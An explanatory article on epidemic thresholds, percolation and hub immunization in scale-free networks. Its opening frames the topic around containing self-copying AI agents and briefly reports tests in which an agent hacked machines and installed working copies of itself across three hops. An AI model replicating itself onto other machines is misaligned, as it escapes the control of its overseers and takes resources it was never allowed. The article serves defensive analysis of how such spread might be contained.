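# Immunizing network hubs, and whether cloud, GPU and payment suppliers are hubs for self-copying AI agents

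## Epidemics on networks and why a few nodes matter so much

Network epidemiology studies how things that pass between individuals, such as diseases and computer viruses, spread through a population in which each individual has contact with only some of the others. Its best-known result is that if a few members have far more contacts than the rest, an infection can persist even when it would die out if everyone had the average number. Those few members also account for most of the spread, so a defender who cannot protect everyone might hope to stop an epidemic by protecting only them.

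The same hope arises with self-copying agents, which are AI systems that can set up working copies of themselves on other machines without human help. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), by Palisade Research, describes tests in which an agent broke into a machine and installed a working copy of itself there, and the copy did the same to the next machine, over a chain of three hops. To stop such an agent, a defender has to disable every copy. But every copy needs a server, often one with graphics processors (GPUs, the chips on which large AI models run), and an agent that does not steal these has to pay for them. If most copies depended on a few suppliers, meaning the companies and markets that provide servers, GPUs, model access or payment services, a defender could concentrate on those suppliers. Whether that would work depends on why a few members of a network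 matter so much, and on whether an agent that one supplier turns away can go to another.

### Nodes, links and models of infection

A network consists of nodes and the links that join pairs of nodes. A node's degree, k, is its number of links, and a hub is a node whose degree is far above the average. P(k) is the share of nodes with degree k. Angle brackets mean an average over all nodes, so ⟨k⟩ is the average degree and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of the squared degrees.

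In a scale-free network, P(k), the share of nodes with k links, falls roughly as k to the power −γ, which is a slow decline. With γ = 3, nodes with 200 links are an eighth as common as nodes with 100, and nodes with 400 are an eighth as common as nodes with 200. A large network with an average of six links per node can therefore still contain nodes with hundreds of links. In a network whose links are placed at random, nodes that far above the average almost never occur. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014), the standard review of the field, puts γ between 2 and 3 for many real networks.

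Two simple models describe the infection. In the SIS model (susceptible, infected, susceptible), a node that recovers can catch the infection again, like a computer that someone cleans but leaves open to the same attack. In the SIR model (susceptible, infected, removed), each node catches the infection at most once and is then permanently removed, like a computer whose owner also fixes the vulnerability. An SIR epidemic always ends, so the question is how many nodes it infects first, while an SIS epidemic can persist at a steady level.

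Both models have one main parameter, the spreading rate λ, which is the rate of infection along a link divided by the rate of recovery. If, on average, an infected machine takes ten days to recover and would pass the infection along any given link once in a hundred days, then λ is 0.1. The epidemic threshold λc is the spreading rate below which an infection dies out. Immunizing a node makes it unable to catch or pass on the infection, which has the same effect on the spread as deleting the node and its links.

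### The threshold when all nodes are alike

Suppose that every node has about the same degree, ⟨k⟩, and that time runs in units of the average infection. An infected node passes the infection along each link at rate λ. As long as few other nodes carry it, one infected node therefore causes about λ⟨k⟩ new infections before it recovers. If this number is below one, each round of infections is smaller than the last, which gives the threshold of a homogeneous network:

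λc = 1/⟨k⟩

The equation behind this also gives the level at which an SIS infection settles. Let ρ be the share of nodes that carry the infection. Then

dρ/dt = −ρ + λ⟨k⟩ρ(1 − ρ)

where the first term counts recoveries and the second counts new infections, with the factor (1 − ρ) because some links lead to nodes that already have it. In the steady state ρ is zero below the threshold and 1 − λc/λ above it.

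Computer viruses did not behave like this. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani's 2001 paper *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks*, which started this line of work, examined records of 814 viruses that the trade journal *Virus Bulletin* had collected between 1996 and 2000. The strains that survived their first two months lasted a long time, with a characteristic lifetime of about 14 months for two of the three main types, even though anti-virus software usually came out within days or weeks of the first report. Yet these strains infected only on the order of one computer in a thousand, or fewer. For ρ to settle at 0.001 in the homogeneous model, λ must lie within about a tenth of one percent of the threshold. One virus might be that close by accident, but it is hard to believe that all the survivors were.

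### The threshold when degrees differ

Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani dropped the assumption that nodes are alike, and their later paper, *Immunization of complex networks*, gives the derivation step by step. The derivation is a mean-field argument, meaning it replaces a node's particular neighbours with an average neighbour. It treats all nodes of the same degree as equivalent, so ρk is the probability that a node of degree k is infected.

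The argument turns on what lies at the other end of a link. A node with k links has k link ends. Someone who picks a link at random and follows it therefore reaches a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩, in proportion to its degree, and any one node with 300 links is a hundred times likelier to be at the end than any one node with 3. Write Θ for the probability that the node at the end of a link carries the infection:

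Θ = Σ kP(k)ρk / ⟨k⟩

A susceptible node of degree k catches the infection at rate λkΘ, since it has k links through which the infection can arrive. Infected nodes recover at rate 1. Where the two flows balance,

ρk = λkΘ / (1 + λkΘ)

When the infection is rare, Θ is tiny and ρk is close to λkΘ, which again is proportional to degree. Putting this back into the expression for Θ gives

Θ ≈ λ (⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩) Θ

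If the factor in front of Θ on the right is below one, a small infection shrinks. If it is above one, the infection grows until saturation stops it. The threshold is the value of λ at which the factor equals one:

λc = ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩

A node's degree is squared because it affects both exposure and transmission. Delboni and Hase (2026) write in *Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Model with Mitigation on Scale-Free Networks* that nodes with more links are more likely to encounter the infection and, once infected, more likely to transmit it. A node with a hundred times as many links as another therefore contributes ten thousand times as much to ⟨k²⟩.

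*Epidemics models in Networks* (Pereira, 2025) connects the formula with the friendship paradox, which is that people's friends have, on average, more friends than they do. The ratio ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ is the average degree of a neighbour, and it equals the average degree of a node, ⟨k⟩, plus the variance of the degrees divided by ⟨k⟩. An epidemic spreads from neighbour to neighbour, so the threshold depends on the neighbours' average degree. If all degrees are equal, the variance is zero and the threshold is 1/⟨k⟩, as before.

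For the SIR model, the same reasoning gives an epidemic threshold of ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩). The denominator subtracts ⟨k⟩ because a node cannot reinfect the neighbor that infected it. The subtraction has a negligible effect when hubs dominate the network.

### A network of 1,000 nodes

Take a network of 1,000 nodes, of which 990 have 3 links each and 10 have 300 each. The small nodes have 2,970 link ends between them and the hubs have 3,000, so

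⟨k⟩ = 5,970/1,000 = 5.97

⟨k²⟩ = (990 × 9 + 10 × 90,000)/1,000 ≈ 909

λc = 5.97/909 ≈ 0.0066

If all 1,000 nodes had the average degree, the threshold would be 1/5.97, or about 0.17, which is roughly 25 times higher than it is with the hubs. The hubs account for 900 of the 909 in ⟨k²⟩, so immunizing them can raise the threshold.

A spreading rate of 0.05 is less than a third of what the infection would need to persist in the homogeneous network. At that rate, the equations above give a steady state in which a hub is infected 88 percent of the time and a small node about 7 percent. A small node causes at most 0.15 new infections on average before it recovers, and a hub up to 15, so without the hubs the infection would die out.

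The figure of 0.0066 assumes that links join nodes at random or, as Delboni and Hase put it, that the contacts change much faster than the infection spreads. Random joining would put about 15 links between each pair of hubs (300 × 300/5,970), but an ordinary network allows only one. *Cut-offs and finite size effects in scale-free networks* describes how, in a finite network, very large hubs force correlations between the degrees of neighbours. Here nearly every link of a hub would have to lead to a small node and nearly every link of a small node to a hub, so the infection would have to alternate between the two. One hub infects up to 300λ small nodes, each of these infects about 3λ hubs, and the infection grows if 900λ² exceeds one, which puts the threshold near 0.03. The threshold is therefore 0.0066 for freely mixing contacts and about 0.03 for fixed links with at most one per pair, both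 far below 0.17.

### Infinite and finite scale-free networks

In a scale-free network, ⟨k²⟩ is a sum of terms proportional to k^(2 − γ). If γ is 3 or less, these terms shrink so slowly that ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network grows and larger hubs appear. The average degree ⟨k⟩ stays finite as long as γ is above 2. So for 2 < γ ≤ 3, the threshold ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ tends to zero, and in an infinite network an infection persists however low its spreading rate. When γ is above 3, the formula gives a threshold that stays above zero.

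No real network is infinite, and a finite one has a largest degree and hence a threshold. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani worked out its size for the Barabási–Albert model, in which a network grows one node at a time and each newcomer attaches m links, preferably to nodes that already have many. This produces γ = 3 and an average degree of 2m. The largest degree is about m√N in a network of N nodes, ⟨k²⟩ is about m² ln N, and so

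λc ≈ 2/(m ln N)

The threshold falls slowly, as 1/ln N. With m = 3, it is roughly 0.10 for a thousand nodes and 0.05 for a million, compared with 0.17 for a homogeneous network with the same average degree. Smaller exponents lower the threshold further. In *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks*, Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated that for γ near 2.5 the threshold is about a tenth of the homogeneous one, even when the largest degrees are only in the hundreds.

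An infection that persists at a low spreading rate also stays rare. In a very large Barabási–Albert network, the infected share is about 2e^(−1/(mλ)), which is about 0.25% for m = 3 and λ = 0.05. This could explain how viruses were both long-lived and scarce without a finely tuned spreading rate. The evidence was indirect, however, because Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani had no map of the contacts through which the viruses spread. They inferred the shape of that network from the structure of the Internet and the similarity of the survival curves.

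Later work on fixed networks, where each node keeps the same neighbours, found that hubs matter even more for SIS infections. A hub infects its neighbours, recovers, and is reinfected by them, so the hub and its neighbours can sustain an infection with little help from the rest of the network. For a star, a single hub with n neighbours, Pereira gives a threshold of 1/√n. *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks* (2010) concludes that on random networks with power-law degrees, the SIS threshold goes to zero whenever the largest degree keeps growing with the network, even for γ above 3, where the degree-based formula gives a positive threshold. Mathematicians have since proved that SIS infections on power-law networks persist at any positive spreading rate, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues report in their review. An SIR infection cannot return to a hub that has recovered, and its threshold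 stays above zero for γ above 3.

Researchers dispute whether real computer networks are scale-free, but the argument requires only very unequal degrees, which the 1,000-node network has without following a power law. Broido and Clauset (2019), in *Scale-free networks are rare*, tested nearly 1,000 networks and found that a log-normal, another skewed curve, fitted most of them as well as a power law or better. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) attributed many of the apparent failures to fit a power law to the networks' limited size. The exponent can also depend on the fitting method. Wang (2026), in *Automatic Threshold Selection Leaves Finite-Degree Bias in Network Power-Law Fits*, applied two methods to 3,440 lists of degrees, and in about a tenth of cases the results fell on opposite sides of γ = 3. If the degrees of a finite network are known, ⟨k⟩/⟨k²⟩ can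 be calculated from them without fitting a curve.

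## Random failures and deliberate attacks on scale-free networks

Immunizing a node has the same effect on an infection as deleting it, so research on how networks break up when they lose nodes also applies to epidemics. Albert, Jeong and Barabási compared two ways of deleting nodes in *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (2000). They removed nodes at random to imitate accidental failures, and in order of degree, highest first, to imitate an attacker who knows the network.

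They tried both on four networks. Two were computer-generated, each with 10,000 nodes and 20,000 links. One of these was a random graph, in which most nodes have close to four links, and the other was a scale-free network of the Barabási–Albert type. The third network was a map of the Internet's autonomous systems, which are networks that each belong to one organisation, such as an Internet provider. The fourth was a sample of the web, with pages as nodes and hyperlinks as links.

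Among other things, they measured the average length of the shortest path between two nodes. In the random graph, this length grew at about the same pace whether they removed nodes at random or removed the most connected ones first. In the scale-free model, removing 5 percent of nodes at random left it unchanged, while removing the most connected 5 percent doubled it. On the Internet map, removing 2.5 percent of nodes at random had no effect, while removing the most connected 2.5 percent more than tripled it.

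They also measured the share of nodes in the largest cluster, where a cluster is a set of nodes that can all reach one another along links. At some critical fraction of removed nodes, the largest cluster breaks into small pieces. The table gives the critical fractions they reported. For the last three networks, these are for removal by degree.

| Network | Nodes | Links | Critical fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
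| Random graph | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.28 |
| Scale-free model | 10,000 | 20,000 | 0.18 |
| Internet map | 6,209 | 12,200 | 0.03 |
| Web sample | 325,729 | about 1.5 million | 0.067 |

Random failures did not break up the scale-free model in this way. When 18 percent of its nodes had failed at random, a cluster of about 8,000 remained, and the detached pieces contained at most five nodes each. A large cluster still remained when 45 percent had failed. Most nodes in a scale-free network have only a few links, so random failures mostly remove nodes that few paths run through.

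### Percolation and the giant component

Percolation theory explains these results and how they depend on the nodes' degrees. It describes the clusters left in a network when each node, or each link, is kept with a fixed probability and otherwise removed. Above a critical probability, one cluster, called the giant component, holds a sizeable share of all the nodes, however large the network is. Below that probability, the largest cluster's share shrinks towards zero as the network grows.

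Whether a network has a giant component depends on the average degree of a neighbour, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, which percolation papers write as κ. Someone who follows a link arrives at a node with κ links on average. One of these is the link just followed, so κ − 1 lead onward. If that number is above one, each step outward reaches more nodes than the step before, and the cluster keeps growing. A randomly wired network therefore has a giant component when

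κ = ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ > 2

Molloy and Reed derived this criterion in 1995. Cohen, Erez and colleagues, in *Resilience of the Internet to random breakdowns*, reached it independently and used it to find out how many random failures a network can take. Suppose that a share f of the nodes fails. Each onward link still leads to a working node with probability 1 − f, so the average number of useful onward links is (1 − f)(κ − 1), with κ calculated from the original degrees. The giant component disappears when this number falls to one, which happens at

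fc = 1 − 1/(κ − 1)

In a random graph with an average of four links per node, κ is 5 and fc is 0.75. Albert and colleagues' figure of 0.28 therefore cannot be the point at which random failures break up their random graph, although they do not say it applies only to attacks.

When γ is 3 or less, ⟨k²⟩ grows without limit as the network gets larger, and so does κ, so fc approaches one. An infinite network of this kind keeps a giant component when any share of its nodes below 100 percent fails at random. For the Internet, Cohen and colleagues took γ to be about 2.5 and the number of nodes to be over a million. κ is then roughly the cube root of the number of nodes, or about 100, and more than 99 percent of nodes would have to fail at random to destroy the giant component.

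The 1,000-node network, with its 10 hubs of 300 links and small nodes of 3, has a κ of about 152. This gives an fc of 0.993, so about 993 of the 1,000 nodes would have to fail at random before the giant component disappeared. As with the epidemic threshold, the figure changes if each pair of nodes can have at most one link, because nearly every link then joins a hub to a small node. A hub reached along a link leads to 299 other small nodes, and each of those leads to two more hubs, so the giant component disappears when 598(1 − f)² falls to one, at about 96 percent. Both figures are rough because at most a few dozen nodes would be left. The network lasts this long because a few surviving hubs can still connect most of the surviving small nodes. If half the nodes fail at random, about five hubs remain, and roughly seven in eight of the surviving small nodes still have a link to at least one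 of them.

However, a giant component can exist and still leave out most of the working nodes. Link, LaViolette and colleagues, in *Parameters Affecting the Resilience of Scale-Free Networks to Random Failures*, simulated networks of about a million nodes with γ = 2.5, in which the most common degree was one. A node with a single link is cut off as soon as its only neighbour fails. The giant component initially held 60 percent of the nodes. After half the nodes had failed, it held only about a quarter of the survivors, and it was gone at a failure rate of 90 percent. Scale-free networks of this sort resist random failure, but much less than the 99 percent figure suggests.

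### Removing the nodes with the most links

Cohen, Erez and colleagues describe in *Breakdown of the Internet under intentional attack* two ways that an attack on the best-connected nodes changes the calculation. The attack cuts off the upper tail of the degree distribution, which supplied most of ⟨k²⟩. It also deletes the hubs' links to the remaining nodes, leaving those nodes with fewer links.

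Many links are lost this way. In a power-law network, the top fraction p of nodes holds a share of about p^((γ − 2)/(γ − 1)) of the link ends. For γ = 2.5 this is the cube root of p, so the top 1 percent of nodes hold about 22 percent of the link ends, and the top 0.1 percent hold 10 percent. As γ approaches 2, a tiny fraction of the nodes holds nearly all the link ends.

Both effects fit into one condition. Let K be the highest degree that the attacker leaves in place. A link leads to a node of degree k with probability kP(k)/⟨k⟩. If k is at most K, the node is still there and offers k − 1 onward links. If k is above K, the node is gone and the link leads nowhere. Setting the average number of onward links to one gives

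Σ k(k − 1)P(k) = ⟨k⟩

where the sum runs only up to K and ⟨k⟩ is the average degree before the attack. Dorogovtsev and Mendes (2001), in *Comment on "Breakdown of the Internet under Intentional Attack"*, derived this form. They showed that Cohen and colleagues had overestimated how much damage scale-free networks withstand, because they had treated degrees as a continuous quantity and so miscounted the nodes with only one link. For the random graph with four links per node, the condition gives a critical fraction of about 0.36, which is much closer to the 0.28 in the table than the 0.75 for random failures.

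If the attacker removes the 10 hubs from the 1,000-node network, or 1 percent of its nodes, the sum on the left becomes 0.99 × 3 × 2 = 5.94. This is just below the average degree of 5.97, so the giant component disappears. If each pair of nodes can share at most one link, the damage is far worse, because at most 30 links remain among the 990 surviving nodes. Random failures would have to remove more than 900 nodes to destroy the giant component.

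*Network robustness and fragility*, by Callaway, Newman and colleagues, solved the problem exactly for any distribution of degrees and any rule that removes nodes according to degree. For a power law with γ = 2.7, the giant component disappears once the top 1 percent of nodes are removed, which makes the network look fragile. Other researchers had called such networks robust based on the same result, because an attacker has to remove every node with more than about 10 links. Callaway and colleagues point out that both descriptions are correct, since so few nodes have more than 10 links. The share of nodes that must be removed usually matters more to a defender with a budget than the number of links those nodes have.

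The exact fraction depends on the least-connected nodes as well as on the hubs. Cohen and colleagues found that networks in which every node has at least a few links withstand a larger attack, but still break up after a finite fraction of nodes is removed. They also found that an attack lengthens paths before the network breaks up. In a well-connected random network, the average path grows only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, but near the critical point it grows with the square root, so the nodes that remain connected are linked by very long routes.

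An attacker also needs to know which nodes are the hubs. In *Stability and topology of scale-free networks under attack and defense strategies*, a model network with γ = 2.5 broke up after losing about 7 percent of its nodes when the attacker knew all the hubs. When the attacker knew each of the top 1 percent of nodes with a probability of only 0.2, the network broke up after losing about 25 percent, still far less than random failures would require. But in an attack on an Internet map of 6,470 nodes, described in *On Intentional Attacks and Protections in Complex Communication Networks*, missing a single node with 1,458 links made the attack far less effective.

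### Epidemics as percolation

The connection with epidemics is exact enough for numerical results to carry over. In *The spread of epidemic disease on networks*, Newman treated an SIR epidemic as percolation on links. A node in this model is infectious only once, so it has one chance to infect each neighbour. If it passes the infection along a link at rate r and stays infectious for a time τ, it succeeds with probability 1 − e^(−rτ). The average of this probability over all links is the transmissibility, T.

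Now mark each link with probability T, to show that the infection would cross it. The nodes that an outbreak eventually reaches are those that someone could reach from the first case by following marked links. A large outbreak is possible only if the marked links join a sizeable share of the nodes into a giant component, which requires T to exceed

Tc = 1/(κ − 1) = ⟨k⟩/(⟨k²⟩ − ⟨k⟩)

This equals 1 − fc, the share of nodes that must keep working for the network to stay connected. In a randomly wired network, the threshold is the same whether nodes or links are removed. When the spreading rate λ is low, T is close to λ, so this is also the SIR threshold from the degree-based argument. Hubs keep a scale-free network connected when nodes fail at random, but they also make it easy for an infection to spread.

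The same calculation can include immunization. If a defender immunizes a random share f of the nodes, a large outbreak requires T(1 − f)(κ − 1) to exceed one. In the 1,000-node network with freely mixing links, the defender would have to immunize about 87 percent of the nodes at random to prevent a large outbreak of an infection with T = 0.05. For an infection that crosses every link it meets (T = 1), the share rises to 99.3 percent, the same as the fraction of random failures that destroys the giant component.

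Destroying the giant component therefore prevents a large SIR outbreak, however infectious the disease is, if the infection starts in only a few places, because it cannot spread beyond the fragments where it began. Most infections can be stopped with less immunization, because an infection that crosses only some links dies out while the giant component still exists. SIS infections have their own immunization thresholds because they can keep circulating inside a fragment.

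Kenah and Robins (2007), in *Second look at the spread of epidemics on networks*, showed that Newman's mapping needs correcting when some nodes stay infectious for longer than others. A node that recovers at once infects none of its neighbours, and one that stays infectious for a long time may infect them all, so transmission along one of a node's links is correlated with transmission along the others. If every node has two neighbours, and half the nodes recover immediately while the other half always infect both neighbours, a first case infects nobody half the time. If the links were independent, each with T = 0.5, it would infect nobody a quarter of the time. Kenah and Robins found that the error affects the chance that a first case starts an epidemic, but not the threshold or the final size of an epidemic. The argument about breaking up the giant component depends only on the threshold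 and final size, so the correction doesn't change it.

### High-degree routers at the edge of the Internet

All these formulas assume that links join nodes at random, given their degrees. Scale-free networks that break this assumption can behave quite differently. *Hierarchical scale-free network is fragile against random failure* (Hasegawa and Nemoto, 2013) analyses a network built by a fixed rule. This network loses its giant component if any fixed share of its nodes, however small, fails at random, yet it keeps a giant component when almost all of its links fail.

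The best-known objection of this kind concerns the Internet. Doyle, Alderson and colleagues (2005), in *The "robust yet fragile" nature of the Internet*, argued that the routers (machines that forward data) with the most links are at the edge of the network, not in its core. A router can handle only a limited amount of data, so it can have many slow links or a few fast ones. Long-distance links are expensive, so providers use routers with many slow links to combine the traffic of nearby users, then send it through the core over a few fast links. The backbone of Abilene, a US academic network that published its exact layout, was a sparse mesh of fast links between routers in 11 cities, with no hubs.

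To find out how much this matters, Doyle and colleagues built small model networks with identical lists of degrees. In one, the hubs sat at the centre and connected to one another. Another followed the design of Abilene and carried more than a hundred times as much traffic. The researchers then deleted up to about a fifth of the routers, the most damaging first, and calculated how much of its original traffic each network could still carry after rerouting. The network with central hubs failed quickly when it lost them. The Abilene-like network held up well. Its most damaging losses were core routers with few links, and losing a high-degree router mainly cut off that router's own users.

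These models were small, and infection differs from traffic because it can spread over a slow link as well as a fast one. But a hub's position matters for both. Immunizing a router at the edge may protect the users behind it while the infection keeps spreading through the core. Doyle and colleagues add that the Internet copes well when parts stop working but badly when parts keep working under hostile control, as with worms and viruses.

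The argument about router hardware does not directly contradict Albert and colleagues' result, because their map showed autonomous systems. *Redundancy and Robustness of the AS-level Internet topology and its models* also found this kind of map extremely fragile when the best-connected nodes are removed first. But *Towards a Theory of Scale-Free Graphs* objects that a node on the map can be an entire network operator, such as Sprint, and that no physical attack corresponds to deleting it. According to *A critical look at power law modelling of the Internet* (2009), data may also be unable to take a path shown on the map, because the links represent commercial relationships that restrict which traffic a network will forward.

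The percolation results still hold for networks whose links are close to random. In other networks, degree predicts the damage from losing a hub only if the high-degree nodes also connect different regions of the network.

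## How immunizing hubs brings the epidemic threshold back

SIS infections have their own immunization thresholds. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani calculated how many nodes a defender must immunize to end such an epidemic. They compared immunizing nodes at random, immunizing a larger share of nodes at higher degrees, and immunizing the best-connected nodes first. Below, g is the immunized share of the network and gc is the critical share, above which the infection dies out.

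### Random immunization

If a random share g of the nodes is immune, a link from an infected node leads to an immune one with probability g. The infection then spreads as if its rate were λ(1 − g), and nothing else in the equations changes. It dies out once λ(1 − g) is below the threshold λc, which gives

gc = 1 − λc/λ

In a homogeneous network with six links per node, λc is about 0.17, so an infection with λ = 0.25 ends when a third of the nodes are immune. Mass vaccination relies on this effect. In an infinite scale-free network with γ of 3 or less, λc is zero and gc is therefore 1, so the defender would have to immunize every node. A finite network needs somewhat less. For the Barabási–Albert model, the formula becomes

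1 − gc ≈ 2/(λm ln N)

With λ = 0.25 and m = 3, the defender would have to immunize 71 percent of the nodes in a network of 10,000, and 81 percent in a network of a million.

Immunizing a smaller share of nodes at random reduces the number of infected nodes, but slowly. Immunizing 80 percent of them lowers the effective rate from 0.25 to 0.05, and the infection still persists at that rate in a very large Barabási–Albert network.

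Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani checked these predictions by simulating an infection with λ = 0.25 on two types of network, with sizes from 10,000 to a million nodes. Half of the susceptible nodes were infected at the start. One type was a Barabási–Albert network with m = 3. The other was a Watts–Strogatz network, made by linking each node in a ring to its six nearest neighbours and then rewiring the links at random, which keeps degrees fairly close to six. The infection disappeared from the Watts–Strogatz network once a fraction gc ≈ 0.385 of nodes was immune, near the predicted 0.36. In the Barabási–Albert network, the infected share declined only gradually as more nodes were immunized. If that network was large enough, the infection settled at a steady level even with half the nodes immune.

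They also simulated the infection on a map of the Internet with 6,313 nodes, 12,362 links and an exponent γ of about 2.2. Immunizing a quarter of the nodes at random cut the infected share by less than half.

### Immunizing a larger share of high-degree nodes

A node with k links catches an infection k times as fast as a node with one link, so a defender can compensate by immunizing more of the high-degree nodes. Let gk be the immune share among nodes of degree k. If the defender chooses gk so that λk(1 − gk) is the same for every degree, the equations for the different degrees become identical, as in a homogeneous network. The infection then dies out when this common value is below one, which requires

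gk = 1 − 1/(λk)

Nodes with fewer than 1/λ links need no immunization. At λ = 0.25, the defender can leave nodes with up to four links alone, but has to immunize half of those with 8 links and 90 percent of those with 40. Adding up the immunized nodes of all degrees in the Barabási–Albert model gives

gc = (mλ)²/3

which is about 19 percent for m = 3 and λ = 0.25, and less than 1 percent for λ = 0.05. The number of nodes does not appear in this formula, so the threshold remains however large the network grows.

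### Immunizing the best-connected nodes first

Targeted immunization protects every node with more than kt links. In the Barabási–Albert model, these nodes make up a share g = (m/kt)² of all nodes and hold a share p = m/kt = √g of all link ends. Immunizing the 1 percent of nodes with the most links therefore disables 10 percent of the link ends.

As with deliberate attacks, the calculation has to allow for both the missing hubs and the links that the other nodes lose with them. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani put both effects into the threshold formula. If the subscript t marks averages that include only degrees up to kt, the critical share satisfies

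(⟨k²⟩t/⟨k⟩t)(1 − p) + p = 1/λ

In the Barabási–Albert model, ⟨k²⟩t is m² ln(1/g). When g is small, p is small too, and ⟨k⟩t is close to the original average of 2m. The condition then reduces to (m/2) ln(1/g) = 1/λ, or

gc ≈ exp(−2/(mλ))

For m = 3, this is about two nodes in a million when λ = 0.05 and about 7 percent of nodes when λ = 0.25.

In the simulation at λ = 0.25, targeted immunization ended the epidemic at gc ≈ 0.16, which the researchers estimated by extending a straight line through the last points of the curve. This is far less than random immunization would need, but more than twice what the formula predicts. Part of the gap arises because the formula assumes that g is tiny, but solving the condition without that assumption raises the prediction only to about 0.084. Most of the gap therefore has another cause, likely the mean-field approximation.

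For weak infections, the formula is much less accurate. Fernley and Jacob (2023), in *Targeted immunisation thresholds for the contact process on power-law trees*, studied SIS infections on random trees, which resemble the surroundings of a typical node in a large random network. According to the formula, a defender can ignore any node with fewer than about m·exp(1/(mλ)) links, a limit that grows exponentially as λ falls. Fernley and Jacob proved that for γ between 2.5 and 3 the limit grows only about as fast as (1/λ²) ln(1/λ). With m = 3 and λ = 0.01, the formula's limit is nearly 10¹⁵ links, while 1/λ² is only 10,000.

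This happens because a hub and its neighbours can keep reinfecting each other. A hub with k links can sustain an infection this way for a time that grows exponentially with λ²k, which is very long once k is far above 1/λ². If the defender leaves such hubs unprotected, immunizing only the larger ones hardly changes the infection's chance of surviving. Immunizing every node whose number of links is above a low enough limit of order 1/λ² makes that chance far smaller, and zero for γ below 2.5. Targeted immunization therefore still works on weak infections, and the share of nodes to immunize is still small, but it is much larger than the exponential formula implies.

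Targeting only has an advantage if the network has hubs. In the Watts–Strogatz network, immunizing the best-connected nodes first worked no better than choosing at random, and the infection again ended when the immunized share reached about 0.385. On the Internet map, immunizing a very small share of the best-connected nodes was enough to end it. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani concluded that protecting the Internet would require a global organisation to secure a small set of high-traffic routers or domains. They could not say how such an organisation would operate on a network that nobody runs as a whole.

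### The 1,000-node network with its hubs immunized

The network with 10 hubs of 300 links and 990 small nodes of 3 links shows the difference clearly. The hubs hold 3,000 of the 5,970 link ends, so p is 0.5025. If the contacts are random, immunizing the hubs leaves each small node with about half of its three links. The ratio ⟨k²⟩t/⟨k⟩t is 3, because all the remaining nodes had three links to begin with, and so

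1/λc = 3 × 0.4975 + 0.5025 ≈ 1.995

Immunizing the biggest hubs, 1 percent of the nodes, raises the threshold from 0.0066 to about 0.50, a factor of 76. A defender who picked nodes at random would have to immunize about 98.7 percent of the network (1 − λc/λ = 1 − 0.0066/0.50) to reach the same threshold, or 987 nodes instead of 10.

If each pair of nodes can have at most one link, immunizing hubs still works better than random immunization, but by a smaller margin. The infection then has to alternate between hubs and small nodes, and random immunization weakens both steps. To stop an infection with λ = 0.5, the defender would have to immunize about 93 percent of the nodes at random. Immunizing the 10 hubs instead would leave at most 30 links, too few for the infection to persist.

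### Leaky protection

So far, an immunized node has been one that never catches the infection. Real protection is often leaky, meaning that it lowers a node's chance of infection without bringing it to zero. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2009), in *Imperfect targeted immunization in scale-free networks*, worked out what happens to the threshold when a defender protects the hubs imperfectly. Suppose that a protected hub catches the infection at (1 − e) times the usual rate, where e is the effectiveness of the protection, and that it spreads the infection as usual once it has it. Then

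1/λc = [Σ(other nodes) k²P(k) + (1 − e) Σ(hubs) k²P(k)]/⟨k⟩

This is the earlier formula ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ with the hubs' part of ⟨k²⟩ multiplied by 1 − e. The inverse of the threshold falls in a straight line as e rises, so the threshold itself stays low for most of the range and rises steeply near the end. In the 1,000-node network the hubs contribute 900 to ⟨k²⟩ and the small nodes about 9, which gives these values:

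| Effectiveness e | 1/λc | Threshold λc |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 0.0066 |
| 0.5 | 77 | 0.013 |
| 0.9 | 16.6 | 0.060 |
| 0.99 | 3.0 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |

Protection that blocks half of all infections only doubles the threshold. At 90 percent, the hubs still contribute 90 to the sum, ten times as much as all the small nodes together. Going from 99 to 100 percent also doubles the threshold.

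With perfect protection the formula gives 0.67, whereas the calculation by Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani gave 0.50, because the two treat severed links differently. When a small node catches the infection from another small node, the link between them must have survived the immunization of the hubs. Each of the node's other two links has survived with probability 0.4975, so it has an average of 1 + 2 × 0.4975 = 1.995 working links. Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani count this way, but Wang and colleagues treat all three links alike, which gives 3 × 0.4975 = 1.49. Their count suits contacts that change quickly, since an infected node then has no particular link back to the node that infected it. On either count, perfect protection of the hubs raises the threshold by a factor of at least 75.

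The same formula applies if a defender protects a share e of the hubs perfectly and misses the rest, or blocks the infection on a share e of each hub's links. In the example, the threshold λc is therefore 0.060 whether the defender protects nine of the 10 hubs perfectly and misses one, or protects all 10 with 90 percent effectiveness.

Wang and colleagues simulated SIR infections under all three kinds of imperfect protection, on a Barabási–Albert network of 10,000 nodes and an Internet map of 6,474 nodes. They averaged at least 10,000 runs, each starting with one infected node. The three thresholds were almost equal on the Barabási–Albert network, and their inverses fell roughly linearly on both networks. Weak protection barely changed the threshold, but it considerably reduced the number of nodes the infection eventually reached, even at λ = 0.25.

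The effect of weak protection on the number infected depends on how many nodes receive it and how fast the infection spreads. Wang and colleagues protected every node with more than four links, so even weak protection covered a large share of all links. In the 1,000-node network, an SIS infection with λ = 0.05 infects about 7.4 percent of the nodes at any one time if none are protected. Protecting only the 10 hubs with e = 0.5 lowers this just to 6.5 percent, because the hubs are exposed so often that they are still infected three quarters of the time. Protection with e = 0.8 lowers it to 3.4 percent, and with e = 0.9 the infection dies out.

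The three kinds of imperfect protection also led to outbreaks of different sizes. Protecting some hubs perfectly led to smaller outbreaks than protecting all of them partially. A partially protected hub that escapes infection at one exposure can still be infected at the next, and hubs have many exposures. Suppose each exposure has a 5 percent chance of infecting an unprotected node, and protection reduces this to 0.5 percent. The chance that a protected node becomes infected is then about 1.5 percent after three exposures and about 78 percent after 300.

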